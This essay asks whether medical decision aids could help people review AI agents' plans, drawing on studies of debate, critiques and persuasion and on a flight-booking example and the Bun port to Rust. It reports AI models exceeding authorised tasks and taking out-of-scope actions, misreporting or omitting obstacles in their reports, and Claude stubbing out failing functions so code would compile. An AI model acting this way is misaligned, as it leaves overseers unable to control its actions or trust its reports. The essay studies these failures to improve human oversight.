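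A better layout might help with this. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a program that shows an agent's plan as a set of cards, one for each step, labelled by type of action. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to train a model that recognises images. In the usual text window, the agent asks which of two software packages to use without showing what comes next. With the cards, the user sees the whole plan and adds a request to save the work at regular intervals.

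This is a sensible way to let people see and edit a plan and add their own requirements. But a user who has never trained a model probably wouldn't know to ask for regular saves. Zhuang and colleagues present three demonstrations, which they say are not a controlled user study, so there are no figures on whether people find more mistakes this way.

### Comparing plans on several criteria

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people two plans to compare, which comes closer to a decision aid. Each scenario described harm an agent had caused on a computer, such as installing malicious software, and two AI-written plans for fixing it. The researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills what they liked and disliked about such plans, and used the answers to draw up eight criteria: thoroughness, focus, likelihood of success, speed,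 preventing the problem from happening again, avoiding new harms, communication, and respect for the user's choices.

In the main study, 230 people rated 1,130 pairs of plans on these criteria and said which plan they preferred overall. Li and colleagues then estimated how much each criterion counted, using a model of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈

where p is the probability that people choose a plan, each x is its rating on one criterion, and each β is the weight that the criterion turned out to have. This is like multi-criteria decision analysis in reverse, because the weights come from people's choices instead of from what they say matters to them. On the whole, people preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones.

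Two people rated 130 of the pairs, and they did not agree much. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.15. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If people pick each of two plans about equally often, a kappa of 0.15 means they agree on about 57 or 58 pairs in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Li and colleagues take this to show that recovering from harm involves trade-offs with no single correct answer. That is plausible for a choice between speed and thoroughness, since a user who needs the computer in an hour might reasonably accept a partial repair. But the likelihood of success and the risk of new harms are matters of fact, and raters may have disagreed about these because they didn't know. The study had no data on which plan would have worked better, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

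Li and colleagues used the ratings to train a program that picks the best of several plans. In a later test, its choices scored 120 Elo points higher than the basic agent's, which means people preferred them in about two out of three comparisons. The program therefore learned something about what people like, but it would also have learned any mistaken beliefs about computer security that the raters shared.

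### Evidence for and against each option

Most AI advice is a recommendation, sometimes with an explanation. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative, evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* The person names the possible answers, and the system gives evidence for and against each without recommending one. The display resembles the columns of a decision aid. Miller hoped that people would think harder if there were no recommendation to accept.

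In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues ran an experiment in which people made decisions about house prices. People who saw evidence for and against the possible answers made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than people who saw a recommendation, but they were slightly more likely to reject the system when it was right. The evidence still comes from the system's model, so if the model has learned something false, the evidence will be false too.

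In debate, a related method, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Early experiments were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short written arguments for competing answers did not help people answer difficult questions about a passage (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*).

Judges did better with longer exchanges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people who had read a story argued about it in front of a judge who hadn't. Judges were right in 74% of cases with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time, and in 84% with two opposing advisers. Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were then right in 88% of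 cases, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

| Experiment | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 60% (no help) | 88% |

The first row better shows what a second adviser adds. The 60% in the second row comes from people who were almost guessing, so part of the improvement comes from getting some information. Trials that compare a decision aid with nothing have the same problem. The debates also took place in favourable conditions, since exactly one of the two answers was correct and the debaters could quote from a story that settled which one.

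Later work moved to questions on which people already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 up to about 10 percentage points more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. Scientists had already checked these claims, but people reviewing an AI plan would often have to judge a prediction that nobody has checked.

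A critique is simpler, because the model only lists what is wrong with a piece of work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues reported that people who read such critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone. McAleese and colleagues tested critiques of computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic model found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Of these kinds of help, critiques apply most directly to plan review, because they point to possible mistakes that the reviewer can check.

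### Advice that persuades

A decision aid should help people choose without pushing them towards an answer, but language models can be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This shows that a company with an interest in the choice could make its "decision aid" very effective at selling. Because the experiments were contests in persuasion, they don't show how far a system told to be neutral would push people.

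In an earlier study of political conversations, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A reader who judges texts by how convincing they are would then be most confident in some of the least reliable ones.

More encouragingly, Khan and colleagues found that debate judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, presumably because a skilled opponent is better at exposing a false argument. But each judge heard both sides, while a person reviewing an AI plan usually gets an explanation only from the system that wrote it, so nobody points out what the explanation leaves out.

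### Catching errors and knowing the facts

The medical trials mainly tested whether people knew facts that someone else had already checked. Someone reviewing a plan has to notice any figures or steps that are wrong.

The two abilities also need different measures. Suppose 10 of 100 AI plans are flawed. One reviewer approves all 100 plans. Another rejects 6 of the 10 flawed plans but also 18 of the 90 good ones.

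| | Approves everything | Reads critically |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans approved | 10 | 4 |
| Good plans rejected | 0 | 18 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 90 | 78 |

The reviewer who reads nothing makes a larger share of correct decisions, but whether that reviewer is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If approving a flawed plan is k times as bad as rejecting a good one, the total harm from mistakes is 10k for the first reviewer and 4k + 18 for the second. The second reviewer is therefore better whenever k is more than 3. The value of k might be about 1 for a wrongly set alarm, and could be 100 or more for a bank transfer that nobody can reverse.

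An experiment therefore has to report over-reliance, which is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, separately from the needless rejection of good output. Readers can partly separate the two using He et al.'s results for each task, but not using the overall averages. A knowledge test can't separate them, because both reviewers in the example could have read a clear summary of every plan and answered every question about it correctly, and one would still have approved all 10 flawed plans.

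## Whether decision aids could support human review of AI plans

The case for using decision aids in plan review is an argument by analogy. Patients who get an aid know more about their options than patients under usual care, and more of them make an informed choice that fits their values. Like a patient, someone reviewing an AI plan faces an expertise gap and has to accept or refuse a proposal, so a similar aid should help the reviewer too.

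This follows only if AI plans share the features of medical decisions that the aids depend on. The trials don't identify those features, and they excluded tools for obtaining consent to a single recommended option, which is the medical situation most like plan review. But anyone who writes a patient decision aid relies on at least six conditions:

1. Someone can list the options.
2. Researchers know how often each outcome follows each option.
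3. The person deciding can say how good or bad those outcomes would be.
4. The decision recurs often enough to repay the work of building an aid.
5. The aid's author is independent of the person who proposes the treatment.
6. The clinician carries out the option that the patient chose.

### Lessons from informed consent

In Menon, Omar and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, a team from computer science, engineering, sociology and medicine compares explanations of AI systems with informed consent to treatment. The paper argues a position and reports no experiment. It draws five lessons:

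- An explanation has value in itself, because it treats people as able to deliberate, even if all they can do is use the system as it comes or not use it.
- It should suit a particular audience and purpose instead of trying to be complete, with more detail where the risk is higher.
- Written rules need professional norms behind them.
- Standards for a good explanation will change, so regulators should plan to revise them.
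- Developers should explain their systems routinely, because people who hear an explanation only after a failure may lose trust in AI generally.

The second lesson supports giving reviewers a short table rather than a full account of the plan. The third is a warning that reviewers might not read even that table. Everyone on the team had filled in a multi-page consent form at the dentist without reading it, and a reviewer who sees the same table above an "approve" button every day could easily approve plans the same way. Menon and colleagues suggest that outside bodies should demand evidence that users understand the explanations. Even that would be too weak for plan review, since a reviewer can understand an explanation and still approve a flawed plan. The first lesson matters less here, because feeling respected doesn't help a reviewer catch a mistake.

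Menon and colleagues also describe where the comparison fails. Consent grows out of a relationship between a doctor and a patient, so it is a better guide to explaining one decision than to explaining how a whole model works. This is a small problem for plan review, which concerns one proposal at a time. A bigger problem is that computing has no equivalent of medicine's self-regulation. Doctors train and correct each other in how to inform patients, and can lose their reputation if they do it badly. Somebody would have to build a similar system for computing.

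Doctors who seek consent usually make a case for the treatment, as Menon and colleagues point out. An AI explanation modelled on consent would likewise make a case for the plan. A decision aid is a better model in this respect, if AI plans meet the conditions that decision aids need.

### Options, outcomes and values

Medicine meets the first condition fairly well, though many aids leave some options out. An agent that books flights can also list its options. But a plan with ten steps can have tens of thousands of alternatives, and the reviewer usually sees just one. A short list of kinds of plan could stand in for the full set: do nothing, do the first part and stop, have a person do the work, or carry out the whole proposal. This list is crude, but it applies to almost any plan and gives the reviewer something to compare the proposal with.

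The known frequencies in a patient decision aid are harder to replace when reviewing an AI plan. Researchers have followed thousands of people who had the same knee operation, but an agent's new plan for one company's files has no outcome data. The reviewer could use the agent's record on similar tasks or rehearse the plan on a copy of the files, but both take many runs to be informative. By the 3/n rule, 75 runs without a serious failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 4%, and it would take about 3,000 such runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

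Agents may also change before anyone can collect that many results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was out by 3 September 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. A company that ran one plan a day between those dates would have had about 75 results, all from the older model.

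AI plans probably meet the third condition best. Most people can say how bad it would be to lose £200 more easily than a patient can say how bad a joint infection would be. Technical outcomes need explaining first, since a manager can't value "fewer unsafe blocks of code" without knowing what it means in crashes or hours of repair. Reviewers also often decide for customers or colleagues, while a patient mostly lives with the result herself. The values exercise could therefore ask for limits as well as ratings, such as a maximum loss or a folder that the agent must never delete. A plan that breaks a limit should come off the list, just as an infused drug would for the patient who refuses infusions whatever their benefit.

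### Who builds the aid

A publisher can afford a good aid for knee replacement because so many people face the decision. If an aid costs F to build and each use brings a benefit b, it pays for itself after N uses when

N × b > F

If an aid cost $50,000 to develop and each use were worth $20, for example, it would need more than 2,500 uses for its benefits to exceed its cost. A plan for reorganising one company's files may come up only once, so an aid for it would have to cost less than $20. For plans that recur, such as refunds or software updates, a developer could write a template for each type, test it properly, and leave blanks for the details of each case. A language model could fill in the blanks cheaply, though rheumatologists rated the factual consistency of model-written aids below acceptable.

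The fifth condition fails if the same system writes both the plan and the aid. Medical aids don't always meet it either, since some don't disclose who paid for them. But the surgeon who proposes an operation rarely writes the aid, whereas an agent may write the plan, the reasons for it and the report on how it went.

A second AI system could check the first, but it adds less protection if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose 10 in 100 plans have a serious flaw and the second system misses 20% of flaws. If its errors are independent of the first system's, 2 flawed plans get through. But if half of the flaws arise because both systems lack the same information, the second system misses all 5 of those and 1 of the other 5, so 6 get through. A system from another company might make fewer of the same mistakes, and so might a check without a language model, such as a spending limit at the bank.

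### Whether the agent carries out the approved plan

A patient who chooses a knee replacement can usually assume the surgeon will perform that operation, but a reviewer who approves an AI's plan can't assume the AI will follow it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that it sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. According to Mint, OpenAI had to weigh persistence on difficult tasks against the risk of unauthorised actions.

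Together, these two faults could defeat any decision aid. A reviewer might understand every figure and choose well, but the AI could then do something else and hide the difference in its report. The press accounts don't show how often this happened. OpenAI did keep the model from the public.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety report, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". According to the card's overview, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model acts as people intend, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work." So at least part of the reporting problem persisted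 after OpenAI shelved the earlier model.

One replacement for the sixth condition is to tell the agent when to stop. OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2, as Search Engine Journal describes it, advises developers to specify the desired outcome and which decisions need the user. Its suggested prompts tell the model to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. This is sensible, but it relies on the agent following instructions, which is in doubt. In simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

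On ordinary tasks, agents seem to follow a written plan closely where it gives an instruction. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents simulated shop, airline and office tasks with two useful pieces of information, either of which they could look up first. Swapping which one the plan prioritized shifted two models' choices by about 60 to 99 percentage points. In a follow-up with three models and no plan, reversing the order of a customer's account list shifted the choice by 63 to 98 points. A reviewer who approves a plan therefore hasn't necessarily approved what the agent will do where the plan gives no instruction. The agents were choosing between two permitted actions, so the experiment did not test whether they would respect a limit that got in the way of their task.

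Restrictions outside the agent are more reliable. A payment card with a low limit, or an account without permission to delete files, works whether or not the agent follows its instructions. The reviewer could also compare the approved plan with a log from separate software instead of relying on the agent's report.

### An aid for booking a flight

A traveller asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon. It proposes the cheapest, which has one stop. An aid for this decision might look as follows, with invented figures:

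| | One stop (proposed) | Direct | Book nothing yet | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | £120 | £190 | Unknown | Current fares |
| Arrives half a day late or worse | 10 in 100 | 2 in 100 | Does not apply | Records of past flights on these routes |
| Refund if plans change | None | All but £30 | Nothing to refund | Fare rules |
| Agent books the wrong flight | Unknown | Unknown | Does not apply | Tests of this version of the agent, if there are any |

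Evidence can fill seven of the ten cells that apply. The price of waiting is uncertain, though past fares would give some idea of it. The nearest evidence for the last row is a simulation by He and colleagues, in which an agent running on a much older model got the flight booking right 90% to 98% of the time.

The traveller supplies her values. Let L be the amount she would pay to avoid arriving half a day late. Ignoring refunds, the proposed flight is better for her when

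120 + 0.10L < 190 + 0.02L

which means when L is below £875. For an ordinary holiday it probably is. If she is going to her sister's wedding, she may well put L higher and choose the direct flight, and the agent couldn't have known this unless she had mentioned the wedding.

This plan comes close to meeting all six conditions. The options are easy to list, millions of people book flights, an independent publisher could write the template, and the traveller can compare the confirmation with her choice. But she hardly needs the aid, because flight-comparison sites already show most of the table and she could look up almost all of the agent's flight information in ten minutes.

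### An aid for the port of Bun

Bun is a program that developers use to run and build software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to specify when to release each piece of memory. Mistakes in doing this cause leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, releases memory automatically in most cases, and its compiler (the program that checks code and translates it for the computer) rejects many of these mistakes.

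*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's AI system Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. One engineer supervised up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. At least one of his claims has outside support from Willison (2026), who found the names of 563 Rust source files, many of them plainly Bun's, in Anthropic's widely used coding tool.

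Sumner had considered several alternatives but ruled out C++, because it would still depend on programmers following a style guide, and a gradual port, because it would need a lot of temporary code. That leaves four options. The table shows what he could have filled in before the work began, judging by his account, with what he learned later in brackets.

| | Keep fixing bugs singly | Stricter rules for Zig code | Port by engineers | Port by Claude |
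|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Estimate: no end | Unknown | Estimate: a year for three people | Unknown (11 days) |
| Cost | Unknown | Unknown | Estimate: three years' salary | Unknown (about $165,000 for the AI) |
| Memory errors | Evidence: they keep appearing | Estimate: fewer, if reviewers enforce the rules | Evidence: the compiler rejects many kinds | Evidence: the same |
| New faults | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (19 known by July) |

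Only three of the 16 cells rest on evidence, and none of those gives a frequency. Even an expert could not have filled in the cells for the proposed plan's time, cost and number of new faults with confidence. Sumner writes that at first he didn't expect the port to work. On 9 May, with 99.8% of Bun's tests already passing, he said there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", according to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*. Five days later he merged the port into the main version of Bun.

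Sumner could discard the code at any point, so he did not have to settle the question in advance. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then had it translate three files before starting on all 1,448. Next came about 16,000 compiler errors, and then the tests. Each stage produced evidence for the next decision for limited effort. By 14 May he was deciding whether to merge the code, test it for longer or throw it away, and he could fill in much more of a table for that decision. Every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted, and merging still did not commit him to a full release.

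The tests left one important cell uncertain. On one version of Linux they made 1,386,827 checks. If those were a random sample of everything people do with Bun, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 2 in a million. But developers had written the checks to test particular behaviour, and most of the 19 later faults came from code that looked the same in both languages but worked differently. In one case, a line checked a condition and also added a file to a list. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust left it out of the version that users get, so a feature broke for some of them. A reviewer impressed by 1.4 million passed checks could easily overlook this kind of fault. Menon and colleagues cite research in which people with and without technical training put too much trust in numbers they didn't understand.

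The agents also did things Sumner didn't intend. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions, and Claude stopped doing this within a few hours. He wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" for tests that could exhaust the computer's memory, so he used the operating system to restrict them. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

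The checkers in the port were only weakly independent of the author. For each copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two others saw only the changes and were told to find errors in them. They caught serious bugs, but they may share the writer's blind spots because they are the same model. Sumner could partly make up for this because he had written the original program. He read some of the old and new code side by side and checked that the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies. Reading all of the million or so new lines at one per second, eight hours a day, would have taken him 35 days.

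So the supervisor in this case lacked time much more than knowledge. A manager at a company that depends on Bun would have had an expertise gap, and she would have learned from the table mostly that nobody knew the answers. That would still be useful if it led her to ask for a three-file trial instead of approving or refusing the whole port.

### Arguments for and against the transfer

One argument for AI decision aids is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but a single multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 do. Zhu, Lu and Ding base a design for human oversight on this difference. They propose that AI systems produce output that people can check and contest without redoing the task. People would judge the output against outside criteria and expert knowledge, and wouldn't need to follow the model's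 internal workings. Bun's tests were outside criteria of this kind, since they were written for the old program and didn't depend on Claude's account of its work.

A sceptic can reply that the multiplication checks the answer completely, whereas the tests missed 19 faults. Omissions are even harder to check. A reviewer can confirm that a plan works by examining that plan, but she would have to examine all the alternatives to confirm that none is better. If the proposer has left out the best alternative or the main risk, the choice can still be wrong even when everything in the proposal is correct. Such omissions occur in practice, and GPT-6.2 Astra was found to omit known obstacles more often than its predecessor.

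An incomplete decision aid can still help reviewers if someone other than the agent writes it. Patients also face omissions. In the recorded conversations about lung-cancer screening, doctors said almost nothing about false alarms. A published list of harms can supply what the doctor left out, and it doesn't have to be complete to give patients a better basis for choosing than they would have without it. But if the agent fills in its own aid, whatever it left out of the plan will be missing from the aid too.

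People also disagree about whether reviewers need to understand a plan's steps or just its outcomes. The optimist argues that reviewers can skip the technical detail, just as the woman with the painful knee doesn't have to know how a surgeon fixes the new joint to the bone. She can ignore the steps because researchers have recorded how other patients fared after the same operation. When a new plan has no such record, its outcomes have to be predicted from its steps, so the prediction is only as good as someone's understanding of them. In the currency task that He and colleagues set, the plan had the right goal but divided the work wrongly, and a summary of the intended outcome would have hidden the mistake.

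Novel plans might still consist of familiar parts with known success rates. If a plan has 20 steps and each works 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the whole plan works

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Early in the port, several copies of Claude interfered with one another's work by running ordinary commands for saving and restoring code in the same set of files. A record of how reliably each command works alone wouldn't have predicted the interference.

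A second AI system could list alternatives and risks. In the experiments on critiques, people found more flaws with this kind of help, but the critics also reported flaws that didn't exist. A longer list is also harder to read, and the second system may have the same gaps as the first. Giving every aid the same fixed rows could reduce both problems. The rows would state what happens if nobody acts, what the worst plausible outcome is, whether anyone can undo it, and where each figure comes from. The list would stay short, and a missing answer would show up as a blank. The agent could still fill a row with something false, so people would have to check a sample of the answers against what happened.

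Decision aids could plausibly help with a narrower set of AI plans: those that recur very often, have results specialists could record, and are still beyond the person who has to approve them. For example, when a small firm needs to update the software on its server, technicians could count how often such updates fail and how long repairs take, while the owner knows what an hour offline would cost her. An independent template could help her weigh these together, much as a decision aid does for a patient with a knee problem. She would need that help more than a traveller needs help choosing a flight.

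A team considering a plan like the Bun port can so far enter only one success in its table. That is weak evidence of how often such ports fail, because even if 95% of them failed, one in 20 would succeed on the first try. The developer also chose to publish this success, and teams that abandon a port are less likely to write about it.
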